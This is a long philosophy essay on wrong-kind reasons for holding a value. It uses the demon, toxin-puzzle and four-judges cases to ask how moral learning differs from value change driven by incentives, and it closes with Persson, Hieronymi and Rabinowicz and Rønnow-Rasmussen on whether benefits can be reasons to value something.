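# Wrong-kind reasons for adopting values, and how to tell moral learning from motivated value change

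## Two kinds of reason for holding a value

In moral philosophy, a wrong-kind reason for valuing something is a consideration that counts in favour of valuing it but has no bearing on whether it is worth valuing. If someone offers you money to love opera, for example, you have a reason to love opera, but you have learned nothing about it. A right-kind reason would be something about opera itself, such as what a good singer can do with a phrase. Philosophers coined these labels in a technical debate over the definition of value, and later applied them to belief, intention and emotion. Some changes in people's values look like learning, while others look like the result of money, pressure or ambition. The labels also help with the question of how these changes differ and whether anyone can tell them apart.

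### The demon and the touchy friend

The stock example comes from a book review that Roger Crisp published in 2000. An evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. The threat makes the saucer, in Crisp's words, "well worth preferring". It does not make the mud valuable in itself, and you could give in without thinking that it did. In *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen changed the case so that the demon demands that you admire him. His threat gives you a strong reason to admire him, but it does not make him any more admirable.

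Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson had already made the same point using a reason against an attitude. In their example, you have a rich friend who is generous but touchy, and who will stop sharing his possessions if he suspects you of envying them. Since envy tends to show in behaviour, you have a good reason not to feel it. But that reason has no bearing on whether his possessions are enviable, and they may well be. D'Arms and Jacobson add that you might also think it mean to be pained by a friend's good luck. This moral objection is equally irrelevant to whether his possessions are enviable.

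Wrong-kind reasons can arise without a demon. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of hedonists, who believe that only pleasure is good for its own sake. A sensible hedonist knows that people who pursue only pleasure get less of it, so he has a reason to care about knowledge or freedom for their own sake, even though he believes neither has any worth of its own. Such reasons don't have to be self-interested. Parents may have a duty to cherish their children however unworthy the children are, and that duty is no evidence of merit in the children. Calling a reason the "wrong kind" is therefore not a criticism of it. Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *What's Wrong With the Wrong Kind of Reasons?*, observe that it is unclear what, if anything, is wrong with such reasons outside the debate over the definition of value.

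The demon's threat is clearly not a merit of the mud, but other wrong-kind reasons are harder to recognize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* discusses the philosopher Berys Gaut's example of a comedy full of hilarious jokes, all so cruel that the audience sits in silence, thinking it wrong to be amused. Gaut himself holds that cruelty always makes a joke less funny, while Jacobson holds that it only makes enjoying the joke morally questionable. If Jacobson is right, an audience that concludes "this isn't funny" has made a mistake. It is an easy mistake to make, because the cruelty is a feature of the joke and so seems relevant to how funny it is. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that a feeling doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. When someone's values shift under pressure, the wrong-kind reason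 is usually hard to recognize, as in Gaut's example, rather than obvious like the demon's threat.

### Why the cases threaten a theory of value

Philosophers took up the demon because he is a problem for an attractive theory of value, the fitting-attitude account. It holds that to be valuable is just to be a fitting object of a pro-attitude. A pro-attitude is any favourable attitude, such as desire, admiration or approval, and it is fitting when its object merits it, as something admirable merits admiration. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen trace the idea to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that the good is what one can love with a love that is correct. A. C. Ewing defended it in the 1940s, and T. M. Scanlon revived it in 1998 in terms of reasons. Scanlon called his version "buck-passing" because, on his view, a thing's goodness is not itself a reason, and the job of providing reasons passes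 to the features that make the thing good. If a drug is safe and effective, those are two reasons to take it, and its being a good drug does not add a third.

The account has two advantages. First, it makes value less mysterious. If having value just is having features that give people reasons to respond, it is clear why we have reason to respond to valuable things. Second, it allows for people to be wrong about what is valuable. On this view, being funny means meriting amusement, so a whole roomful of normal people can laugh at something that isn't funny.

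Now write the account down in Scanlon's terms:

> X is valuable just when there is sufficient reason to have a pro-attitude towards X.

The demon's threat looks like sufficient reason to prefer the mud, so by the formula the mud is valuable, which is absurd. A defender might answer that the mud has a sort of indirect value, since without it there would be nothing to prefer and no way to escape the pain. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give three replies. First, people can desire things that do not exist, so the attitude may not require the mud to exist. Second, without the mud there might have been no threat either. Third, the account is supposed to cover things worth favouring for their own sake, and the demon can require you to favour the mud for its own sake.

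The obvious fix is to say that X is valuable when there is sufficient reason to favour it, not counting reasons of the wrong kind. But if we define wrong-kind reasons as those that have nothing to do with X's value, the definition of value becomes circular. In *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, Gertken and Kiesewetter say the remaining task is to find a criterion that separates the two kinds without using the value concepts the account was meant to explain. They list five main proposals and report that none has won wide acceptance.

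Someone who rejects the fitting-attitude account avoids this circle but still has to explain the demon case. Admiring the demon would be good for you, and might even be your duty if he threatened other people's children, but admiration still would not fit him. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, argues that fittingness belongs to a third family of normative categories, with its own logic, alongside the good and the required. If that is right, an attitude does not become fitting by being good or required, however good it is or however strong the duty.

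### Object-given and state-given reasons

In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), Derek Parfit had already drawn a distinction between reasons for desires that seemed to suit this problem. Object-given reasons to want something come from facts about the thing, while state-given reasons come from facts about having the desire. Either kind can be intrinsic, where something is good in itself, or instrumental, where something has good effects. For example, when a person is in pain, friends who want the pain to end may have all four kinds of reason to want this.

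| | Intrinsic | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given | The end of the pain would be good in itself | The end of the pain would let the sufferer enjoy life again |
| State-given | Wanting the pain to end is good in itself | Wanting the pain to end comforts the sufferer, who feels the sympathy |

As the instrumental column shows, benefits can provide both object-given and state-given reasons. The difference is whether the benefit comes from the object or from someone's valuing it. A patient who prefers a drug because it works has an object-given reason, since the drug produces the benefit. If the manufacturer paid patients to be fond of the drug, their reason would be state-given, since the fondness would produce the benefit.

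Crisp's mud example fits Parfit's distinction, since you avoid pain by preferring the mud and gain nothing from the mud itself. The demon who wants admiration is harder to classify, because his readiness to punish is a fact about him, and he is the object of the attitude. For this and other reasons, philosophers dispute whether Parfit's distinction matches the one between the right and wrong kinds of reason, and several have tried to repair it or draw another. "Right-kind" and "wrong-kind" are therefore best used for the contrast that needs explaining, and "object-given" and "state-given" for one explanation of it.

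### Four marks of the difference

If the explanation of the contrast is in dispute, we need a way to recognise the contrast without it. In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, Mark Schroeder (2012) collects four features that distinguish the two kinds of reason without relying on a theory of the difference. He starts with belief, and with two famous attempts to give people reasons to believe in God.

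Anselm, the medieval theologian, offered what he took to be a proof. Pascal, in the seventeenth century, offered a wager. Let *p* be your probability that God exists, and suppose only that it is above zero. If you believe and God exists, your reward is infinite. If you believe and God does not exist, you lose something finite, *c*, in wasted Sundays and forgone pleasures. The expected value of believing is then

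*p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *c* = ∞,

while a life without belief offers at best some finite sum. Belief wins at a probability of one in two, and it wins just as easily at one in a billion. The calculation takes *p* as an input and leaves it where it was. Someone who accepts every step has no more evidence of God at the end than at the beginning.

Schroeder's first mark is how easily a reason motivates someone. A person convinced by Anselm's argument will simply believe, while a person convinced by Pascal's has to go about it indirectly, perhaps by taking the Eucharist more often and not discussing theology with atheist friends. Some philosophers say it is impossible to believe directly on Pascal's grounds, but Schroeder needs only the weaker claim that it is much harder than believing on Anselm's.

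The two kinds of reason also differ in how they bear on rationality. Anselm's argument, if it works, makes belief in God more rational as a belief. Pascal's does not, though following it may be sensible in some broader, practical sense. A related but distinct difference concerns correctness. A belief is correct when it is true, and Anselm's considerations bear on whether God exists, while Pascal's do not. Finally, Schroeder says that reasons like Pascal's have a recognisable flavour, so someone who has met one can recognise similar reasons for other attitudes.

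Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a related case. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink it the following afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will reach your account in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You need not actually drink the toxin, and you may change your mind as soon as you have the money.

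The million is hard to win because you can predict what you will do tomorrow. By ten in the morning, before you have to drink, you will either have the money or not. Drinking won't change that and will make you sick for a day, so you will be better off not drinking either way. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and a person who plans not to drink does not intend to. Fear of the toxin isn't the obstacle, since you would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. You could try to give yourself a reason to drink by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, but the contract rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

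Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and that people can't form them on command. He also concludes that a reason to intend to do something may not be a reason to do it. In this case, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. He compares this to belief, where evidence limits what people can bring themselves to think.

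Most of Schroeder's marks carry over. The prize is far harder to act on than an ordinary reason for drinking would be, it does not make the intention to drink more rational as an intention, and the case has the flavour of Pascal's wager. Correctness is the doubtful mark, because philosophers disagree about what it would mean for an intention to be correct. Some marks can also be present without the others. In an earlier example of Schroeder's, somebody offers you ten dollars to tie a knot the wrong way. The money does not make that the correct way to tie the knot, but it will easily motivate you, and you may be quite rational to take it. Gertken and Kiesewetter say that all the marks are open to dispute. Flavour in particular is little more than a report that the cases seem alike. Ease of motivation is the most useful of the four for thinking about how values change, because it predicts that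 a person who stands to gain from an attitude will usually need an indirect way to acquire it.

### Valuing and believing good

Schroeder's marks apply to single attitudes, but valuing combines several. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) describes Samuel Scheffler's account, on which valuing something for its own sake has four parts. Someone who values opera believes that it is good. She is open to a range of feelings about it, such as ecstasy at the finale and disappointment when bad weather cancels the performance. She experiences those feelings as appropriate. She also treats facts about opera as reasons when deciding how to spend an evening.

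Believing that something is good without valuing it is common and harmless. You can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and never feel moved to open one. People have limited time and feeling, but they can judge any number of things to be good. Kubala argues that people can also value something without believing it is good. His character Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, starts watching matches in pubs, learns the players' names, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He finds his frustration perfectly appropriate, but he still says football is not a worthy pursuit. Scheffler would have to deny that Rafael values football or credit him with a hidden belief that it is worthwhile. Kubala thinks the only evidence for such a belief would be Rafael's feelings and habits themselves.

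The disagreement affects whether a person could take on a value in return for a bribe. If valuing something must include believing that it is good, the bribe faces the same obstacle as Pascal's convert, because belief responds to evidence. If Kubala is right, the feelings and habits might come first, and practice or good company can often change those where an incentive could not change a belief. Kubala does not draw that conclusion, but it fits his example of Rafael, who came to value something through a few weeks in a pub.

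Here, to value something is to care about it for its own sake, with the feelings, choices and judgments that normally go with caring. Kubala's test is whether you would feel any loss in giving the thing up once the same benefits were available elsewhere. If you value it only as a means, you would not. The hedonist who took up knowledge for the pleasure in it has followed his own theory's advice only if he would feel that loss.

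### A judge who comes to value mercy

Suppose a judge sentences offenders strictly by the rules and gives mercy no weight. Mercy here just means a willingness to punish less than the law allows out of concern for the offender.

Some years later she values mercy. She believes in it, feels uneasy when she hands down a long sentence, and treats an offender's prospects as a reason for leniency. There are four versions of how she came to value mercy.

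1. The visiting judge goes to see the prisons she sends people to. She meets a man whose children stopped writing in his fourth year, and another who is plainly harmless now and has nine years left. What the sentences do to prisoners moves her, and she comes to value mercy.
2. The paid judge hears that a donor gives money to judges who value mercy. There is a drug that instils the value. She takes it, wakes up caring about mercy, and collects the money.
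3. The contented judge notices that merciful judges live more happily than severe ones. She wants to live like that, so she seeks out their company, reads what they read and practises leniency in small cases until the concern comes naturally.
4. The ambitious judge wants a promotion, and the committee favours judges who value mercy. She never sets out to change. Over some months the arguments for mercy, which she used to find weak, begin to look strong to her, and she believes that their strength is all that moved her.

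In Parfit's terms, the visiting judge responds to object-given reasons, because she sees effects of punishment that mercy would prevent. The money, the happiness and the promotion are state-given reasons, because they come from valuing mercy and would come even if mercy were worthless. Schroeder's point about motivation explains why the last three stories need some indirect route from the incentive to the value. The paid judge cannot value mercy simply to get the money, just as Kavka's reader cannot intend to drink simply to get the million, so she uses a drug of the sort that the billionaire's contract would forbid. The contented judge uses a slower indirect method. The ambitious judge uses none that she knows of. Her incentive affects how the arguments look to her, which makes hers a case of motivated value change, in which what a person stands to gain changes her values without her noticing.

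We can ask three questions about each version. Is it correct to value mercy? Does the judge benefit from valuing it? Did she learn to value it? Whether valuing mercy is correct depends on mercy and not on the judge's history, so the answer is the same in all four versions, and even the paid judge may have acquired the right value. The benefit differs between versions, since the visiting judge might only lose sleep and gain a reputation for softness, while the other three do well out of their new concern.

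It is hard to tell which of the judges learned their values. A value is learned if a person holds it because she came to appreciate what makes its object worth valuing, and installed if something else produced it, whether through other people's efforts or her own. The visiting judge is the best candidate for learning and the paid judge is the worst. The contented judge started from a benefit, but during her months among merciful colleagues she may have encountered the same things the visiting judge saw. The ambitious judge was won over by arguments that may be good, and she may now understand them.

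An answer to one of these questions seldom settles another. A value adopted for money may still be correct, and someone can hold a correct value without having learned it. But learning a value, on this definition, requires the value to be correct, just as knowing something requires it to be true. Nobody can come to appreciate what makes mercy worth valuing unless mercy is worth valuing. If mercy in a judge is just weakness, the visiting judge was sincerely moved but did not learn its worth.

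### The long reflection

The same questions arise on a much larger scale in the long reflection, a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* defines it as a hypothetical period in which humanity works out how best to realise its long-term potential. It would begin once people had reduced the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophe to an acceptable level, and it would come before any irreversible step, such as settling other star systems. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years. In Ord's words, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, we would "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, spoke instead of working out what is ultimately of value, which more clearly assumes that there is something to find out. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*,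 questions whether humanity could ever reach such a period. The EA Forum page also records the objection that safety and open options trade off against each other, so people could not first secure safety and then enjoy open options.

People's values would certainly change over so long a period, and the purpose of the reflection would be to change them for good reason. Some new values would spread because people had come to see what was worth valuing, but others would still spread because holding them attracted donors, led to promotions or made life happier. Could people living through the change use the distinction between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons to tell moral growth from corruption before they acted on their new values? Parfit, Schroeder and Kavka wrote about individual people and single attitudes. None of the arguments described above concerned a long period of reflection by a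 whole civilisation, so applying them to one needs a separate defence.

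## The view that benefits are never reasons to value something

Several philosophers deny that the demon's threat is any kind of reason to admire him, although the phrase "wrong-kind reason" suggests that it is. They grant that the threat gives you an excellent reason to want to admire him, to try to, and to swallow a pill that would make you. But wanting to admire someone is a different attitude from admiring him, and on this view everyday speech fails to distinguish the reasons for the two. In the judges' case, the view implies that the donor's money was a reason to take the drug but never a reason to value mercy.

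### Wanting to admire the demon

Parfit takes this position in passing. He writes that what we call a state-given reason for a desire is "better regarded" as an object-given reason for something else, namely wanting the desire and trying to acquire it. When you want to admire the demon, the object of your wanting is your own admiration, and the safety it would bring is a fact about that object. One of Parfit's characters shows how natural it is to want a state of mind for its effects. A power-hungry politician basking in the sun says he is doing it for enjoyment, which baffles people who know him because he never does anything for enjoyment. He then explains that his doctor has told him to relax or lose his health, which would get in the way of his pursuit of power. You could likewise want to admire a demon for the effects of admiring him, and nobody would conclude that you had found something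 admirable in him.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that you have a reason to want to admire the demon, but they think you then have a reason to admire him too. If the good effects of an action are a reason to do it, they ask, why shouldn't the good effects of an attitude be a reason to have it?

Persson replies in *Primary and Secondary Reasons* that a reason to want an attitude isn't always a reason for the attitude itself. He points out that nobody thinks a reason to believe that you believe something must also be a reason to believe it. Your diary may be good evidence that you believe your brother hates you without being any evidence that he does. Persson also changes the timing of Crisp's example, so that the demon will hurt you unless, on Friday of next week, you desire a saucer of mud. You now have a reason to want to have that desire on Friday, but it is unclear what it would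 mean to have a reason today for the desire itself. You have no reason to want the mud now, since the demon doesn't care what you desire today. And if he wipes your memory on Thursday, you can't form the desire on Friday on the basis of a reason you had the week before.

Persson's own test is to ask which response a piece of reasoning directly justifies. Take Pascal's wager, written out as reasoning:

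> I will gain eternal bliss if, and only if, I believe that God exists.
> I want eternal bliss.
> So …

This reasoning could end in a desire to believe in God, but not in the belief that God exists, because nothing in the first two lines supports the truth of that belief. Persson calls a consideration a primary reason for an attitude if you could form the attitude as the immediate conclusion of such reasoning. Pascal's reward is a primary reason for wanting to believe but only a secondary reason for believing, since you would still need some other way to form the belief. Signs of design in nature, if there were any, would be a primary reason for believing. Similarly, the demon's threat is a primary reason for wanting to desire the mud and a secondary reason for desiring it.

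A quick response is not enough to pass the test. If a friend mentions that she has just had an ice cream, you may want one at once, but her having had one isn't your reason. Her remark made you think of how delicious ice cream is, and you take that to justify your desire. The test also doesn't depend on the limits of human willpower. Persson imagines that you could produce a desire for mud at will. You would still be producing it because you wanted to have it, so the threat would directly justify only your wanting to have the desire. The paid judge's drug gives her roughly this power, and on Persson's account it does not turn the money into a reason to value mercy.

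In reply to the comparison with useful actions, Persson says that a reason to do something is a reason to want, intend or try to do it. The good effects of an action justify wanting to do it, just as the good effects of an attitude justify wanting to have it. But a person who wants to raise her arm can usually just raise it, while a person who wants to admire a demon has to look for something admirable in him.

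Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also describe a courtier who has good reason to be angry with the queen but is afraid of enraging her. They object that if his fear gives him no reason against the anger itself, he can only wish in vain that he did not feel it. Persson thinks the courtier would probably get his wish, because he would try not to think about what the queen had done and his anger would fade. This reply is realistic, and it also supports Persson's distinction, because the courtier gets rid of his anger without changing his mind about whether the queen deserves it.

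The weak point is the notion of good practical reasoning. In good reasoning to a belief, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. But desires are not true or false, and Persson admits that we understand justification less well when the conclusion is a desire. Someone could insist that "admiring him will save me, so I'll admire him" is good reasoning. To show what is wrong with it, we need to know more about what admiring someone involves.

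### Reasons as answers to questions

Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, offers an account of what such attitudes involve, but she begins with a problem for her own side. Philosophers commonly explain a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, and she argues that benefits fit this definition. If supposing something for the sake of argument would move a discussion forward, that counts in favour of supposing it. Likewise, if believing something would advance my career, that seems to count in favour of believing it. If benefits are reasons, they also bring their own standard of rationality, which a man meets by believing whatever will save his life, so it doesn't help to reply that only evidence can make a belief rational. We may feel that this is the wrong kind of rationality, but we would still have to explain that feeling.

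Her point is most damaging to Parfit. He explains reasons as facts that count in favour of an attitude or act, but he treats the facts that make a desire useful as reasons for something else, without explaining why they don't also count in favour of the desire. Anyone who denies that benefits are reasons for an attitude needs either a test like Persson's or a different account of what a reason is.

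Hieronymi instead proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. She argues that a fact becomes a reason only by playing a part in reasoning, and that people reason when some conclusion is unknown or in doubt. For example, the fact that her office is on the third floor might be a reason to take the lift, the reason her students don't visit, or a reason to think herself highly favoured.

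Her main example is about belief. A mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler committed a crime, and you are such a terrible liar that your only hope is to believe it. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it, while the mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe he did. If you find the evidence of his guilt conclusive, you thereby believe he did it, and no further step is needed. If you instead find the threat conclusive, you have formed a belief about a belief, that it would be good to believe him guilty, and you may still think he is innocent.

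Hieronymi calls a reason for an attitude "constitutive" when it bears on a question and settling that question amounts to having the attitude. She calls it "extrinsic" when it shows only that the attitude would be good to have. The mob's threat is an extrinsic reason for believing that the butler is guilty, but a constitutive reason for believing that this belief would be useful. Her conclusion is close to Parfit's, but she also explains why benefits are not "really" reasons for the belief, which is that you could be fully convinced by them and still not have it.

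Intention works in the same way. A government may be convinced that intending to retaliate against attack would be good because it would deter enemies. Whether to retaliate is a separate question, and once deterrence has failed the answer may well be no. Intending to retaliate amounts to settling that question in favour of retaliating, so a government can be convinced that the intention would be useful without having it.

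| Attitude | Question that a person with the attitude has settled | Question on which its benefits bear |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the butler did it | Did he do it? | Would it be good to believe that he did? |
| Intending to retaliate | Shall we retaliate? | Would it be good to intend to? |
| Valuing mercy | Perhaps: is mercy worth caring about for its own sake? | Would it be good to value mercy? |

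One consideration can bear on both questions. If a host complains that you don't intend to come to her party, her complaint is about your intention, but it may also give you a reason to come. Or suppose you are hiring someone to run a propaganda campaign, and a candidate convinces you that it would be good to believe she is the best person for the job. Her success in convincing you is some evidence that she is. Hieronymi concludes that we can't sort reasons just by asking whether they are about the attitude or its object.

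Persson reaches the same conclusion using the example of the demon who wants admiration. You might make yourself admire him to escape punishment, or you might admire him because you are impressed by how efficiently he punishes. The fact about him is the same in both cases, but in the second it is your primary reason for admiring him, though a bad one. So the view is that the benefits of an attitude are not reasons for it merely because they are benefits, which is a little narrower than the slogan that benefits are never reasons to value something.

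### What question does valuing settle?

Some states of mind, such as imagining, don't consist in having settled a question. If someone asks you to imagine that there is no heaven, the evidence for heaven is irrelevant, and the request is a good reason to imagine it. Hieronymi says supposing and imagining are like actions in this respect. If valuing were like imagining, a donor's money could be as good a reason to value something as any other.

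She gives two arguments that valuing is more like belief. First, when you ask a person why she admires something, you are asking for her reasons, not how she came to admire it. If admiring were like imagining, "because it pays" would be a proper answer, and people would not find the demon's threat an odd reason to admire him, as they do. Her second argument, in a footnote, seems stronger. If you could take up an attitude just by deciding that it would be good to have, the attitude could not express a conviction that its object has value.

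The second argument assumes that valuing something does express such a conviction. Kubala's Rafael challenges that assumption, because he is absorbed in football and thinks it a waste of time. But even Rafael finds his frustration at a defeat appropriate, which looks like an answer to some question about what happened on the pitch. On Scheffler's account, valuing also includes a belief that the thing is good, and Hieronymi's treatment of the butler applies directly to that belief. The disposition to take something into account when deciding what to do is harder to classify. A judge could adopt a rule of considering each offender's prospects because the rule would please a promotion committee. She would be weighing mercy in her decisions, but she might not care about it. Hieronymi does not discuss Scheffler's account or divide valuing this way. Her argument, applied to his account, is strong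 for the belief, plausible for the feelings and doubtful for the disposition.

She does say how she would treat one feeling, resentment. To resent someone may be to have settled several questions together: whether there was a genuine wrong, what standing the wrongdoer has, what standing you have, and whether the wrong still matters. Excusing someone changes your answer to one of the first three, and forgiving changes your answer to the last. Resentment is also exhausting, which is a good reason to get rid of it. You can't forgive someone for that reason, but you might take a drug to end the resentment.

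Hieronymi has no such list for valuing, and she expects that finding the questions behind admiring, cherishing and other forms of valuing will be slow and piecemeal. She also doubts that a complete list would yield a theory of value. We can know which question a reason bears on without knowing whether it is a good reason or what the right answer is. For example, someone who admires a tyrant for his ruthlessness has the right kind of reason, but a terrible one.

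Persson also worries that the fitting-attitude account becomes circular again. If wanting something commits you to an answer to any question, the question seems to be whether the thing is desirable. This is less of a problem for sorting changes of value, because we can take the idea of value for granted when we do that.

### Does anyone need so strong a claim?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* describes denying that benefits are reasons for attitudes as "highly committing" and points out that a fitting-attitude theorist can do without this denial, by allowing reasons of both kinds and defining value by the right kind alone. Those who do deny it have to say that almost everyone confuses reasons to desire something with reasons to get oneself to desire it. Independent support for this claim would help, especially as critics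 can point to cases where only a certain belief would save the world.

In *Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason* (2012), Jonathan Way argues that the demon's threat gives you reason to wish you valued him, and to make yourself do so, but no reason to value him. He supports this by looking at how a reason for one thing gives rise to reasons for others. A simple case shows the sort of pattern involved. Evidence that it rained last night is also evidence that the grass is wet. A prize for believing that it rained gives you no reason to believe anything about the grass, but it does give you a reason to visit a hypnotist who could make you believe that it rained. This is what you would expect of a reason to bring about a belief.

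Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Dissolving the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, argues that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. When a demon threatens you, you have a reason to admire him for his own sake.
2. A consideration is a reason for an attitude only if somebody could have the attitude for that reason.
3. If a feature of one thing is a reason to admire it for its own sake, then the same feature in another thing is, other things being equal, a reason to admire that too.

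The supposed reason must be either the threat or some feature of the demon. If it is the threat, the second claim rules it out. If someone says that she admires the philosopher John Rawls for his own sake, for his generosity and hard work, but only because admiring him will help her become as successful as he was, she seems to contradict herself. If the reason is a feature of the demon, Cosker-Rowland argues, it conflicts with the third claim. The first claim is the one to give up, because we can explain why it seems true even if it is false. People mistake a reason to want to admire the demon for a reason to admire him.

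Cosker-Rowland's argument bears more directly on values than the other does, since to value something is to care about it for its own sake. A bribe can cause a person to care about mercy for its own sake, but it can't be her reason for caring about it in that way. An opponent could still reject the second claim and hold that there are reasons nobody can directly act on.

### Heuer on belief and intention

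Heuer (2018), in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, agrees that there is a clear contrast in the case of belief. You can't reason your way from the benefits of a belief to the belief, and you are not irrational if you fail to respond to them. She denies that intention shows the same contrast. If the demon demands that you intend to swallow the mud and does not care whether you swallow it, you can simply swallow it, and you will have done so intentionally. Acquiring the intention in this way is not irrational. By contrast, if you arranged your life so that you came to believe in the butler's guilt, the belief would still be irrational.

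Hieronymi can accept this case. She describes a similar one, in which a scientist with an intention detector asks you to intend to drink some water, and you drink it. Here the usefulness of the intention bears on whether to drink. Heuer's case of Julie, a young author, is harder for Hieronymi. Julie has many reasons to write a novel: she would enjoy it, for example, and it would launch her career. Heuer argues that she needs to *intend* to write one because nobody finishes a novel without organising her life around it, and an intention helps her do that. On this view, the most common reason for forming an intention is a benefit of having it. If the thought of a novel would daunt Julie, she might do better to intend to write a short story and let it grow. Her reason for writing a novel would then give her a reason to intend something else.

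A defender can reply that Julie has reasons to write, and that the benefit of intending never has to justify an intention by itself. Heuer herself says that when an intention is useful in this way, there is always some reason to act as intended. Where there is no such reason, as in Kavka's toxin puzzle, the benefit is not enough. The reply saves part of the view, but the case of Julie's short story shows that benefits can help to settle which intention a person should form. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* raises a separate difficulty, based on reasons against intending.

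In another of Heuer's examples, a friend who understands medical research tells you that a certain scientist's work is brilliant, and you come to admire the scientist. Your friend's word is a sensible basis for admiring the scientist, but it is not part of what makes her admirable, so a theory that defines value by reasons for admiration must leave it out. Heuer infers that the theory of value needs one distinction and the general theory of reasons another, and that philosophers should stop using the labels "right kind" and "wrong kind" outside the theory of value. She thinks we have to study an attitude to understand the reasons for it. People take up many of their values on trust, and her example suggests that they can do so for a relevant reason before they appreciate for themselves what makes something worth valuing.

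Her warning limits what we can infer about valuing from the butler example. But valuing is more than a policy. It also includes the belief that something is good and feelings that seem to fit it, and these look more like belief than like Julie's intention. Her criticism therefore doesn't defeat the case against counting benefits as reasons for those parts of valuing.

### Managing one's own values

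This view has a fairly direct consequence for how values change over a life, though none of these philosophers set out to explain that. If the benefits of valuing mercy are reasons only to want to value it and to get oneself to value it, then a person who acts on them is managing herself. Hieronymi compares beliefs acquired for their benefits to falling asleep or falling in love. You may have good reason to bring these about, but you don't do so simply by finding the reason convincing.

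Managing yourself can be wise, and even a duty. A father who feels little for his difficult daughter may do right to spend more time with her until he cherishes her. On this view, we assess the change separately from the attitude it produces, because either can go well or badly without the other. We can ask whether he had good reason to change himself and used decent means, and we can ask what reasons he now has for cherishing her. The benefits are relevant only to the first question. According to Hieronymi, a person whose attitude settles a question has to answer for that attitude however she acquired it. If someone asks the father what he sees in his daughter, he does not answer by saying that he has been happier since he began to love her.

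Self-management can also affect which reasons a person encounters. Persson says that someone who wants to believe in God may look for evidence in favour and suppress the evidence against. If this works, her belief will rest on primary reasons, because arguments about God will have convinced her, but she will have searched only for arguments on one side. Similarly, someone could hold a new value entirely for reasons of the right kind and still have been badly placed to judge it.

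This view gives a clear verdict on two of the four judges. The visiting judge saw what long sentences do to prisoners, which bears on whether mercy is worth valuing. Her reasons are therefore of the right kind, though the view doesn't settle whether they are good enough. The paid judge had a reason to take a drug but no reason to value mercy. Once the drug makes her value it, she may be unable to defend her commitment, because the donor's payment explains why she values mercy but doesn't justify it.

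The contented judge also managed herself, but more slowly. The happiness of merciful judges gave her reason to seek out their company and practise leniency, but it was never a reason to value mercy. She also has reasons of the right kind if she noticed things about offenders along the way that now seem to her to make mercy worthwhile, but not if all she can say is that she is happier.

The ambitious judge is a difficult case for this view. She never decided to change, so she did not manage herself. The promotion helped make the arguments look strong to her, but it was not her reason for anything she did. The arguments are about mercy, she takes them to settle whether mercy is worth valuing, and she finds them convincing, so on Hieronymi's account they are reasons of the right kind. We can still ask whether the arguments are good, but if they are, this view cannot distinguish her from the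 visiting judge, because it classifies only the reasons people have for their values, not what made those reasons persuasive to them.

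## The view that benefits can be genuine reasons to value something

Everyone in this debate agrees that the donor's money gave the paid judge a reason to take the drug. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that people in her position also have a reason to hold the attitude itself. On their view, any good that an attitude would do is a reason to have it, even when its object is worthless.

### The parallel with action

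If jogging is good for your heart, that is a reason to jog, and it would be strange to call it only a reason to want to jog or to get yourself to jog. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the same is true of useful attitudes. On their view, you have reasons to want a useful attitude and to try to acquire it because you have a reason to have it.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree with Parfit most clearly about one of his own examples. You know that you will be tortured tomorrow. If you wanted to be tortured, you would at least spend tonight looking forward to it. Parfit says that it would be irrational to want torture for its own sake, though it might be rational to make yourself want it, and he calls this "rational irrationality". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that you do have a reason to want to be tortured. They think Parfit's phrase suits cases like Kavka's toxin puzzle,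 where acting on the rewarded intention would harm you. Wanting tomorrow's torture leads to no harmful act. The benefit comes from the desire itself, so they say you have a reason for the desire. This is less odd than it sounds, because nobody is claiming that torture is desirable.

The parallel doesn't settle the matter, because Persson can accept it and treat reasons for actions, too, as reasons to want or try to act. A defender of the parallel has to show that benefits can support the attitude itself.

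Christian Piller's work suggests one way to do this. In *Normative practical reasoning* (2003), he distinguishes content-related from attitude-related reasons for believing, wanting and intending, which is close to Parfit's distinction. The established view is that there are no attitude-related reasons for belief. In *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006), he argues that the usual grounds for this view do not carry over to preferences. So a person could accept what Hieronymi says about the butler and still think the demon's threat is a reason to prefer the mud. The same position is possible for valuing. Someone who values opera believes it is good and also tends to prefer an evening of opera to an evening of something else. A bribe might be a reason for the preference without being a reason for the belief.

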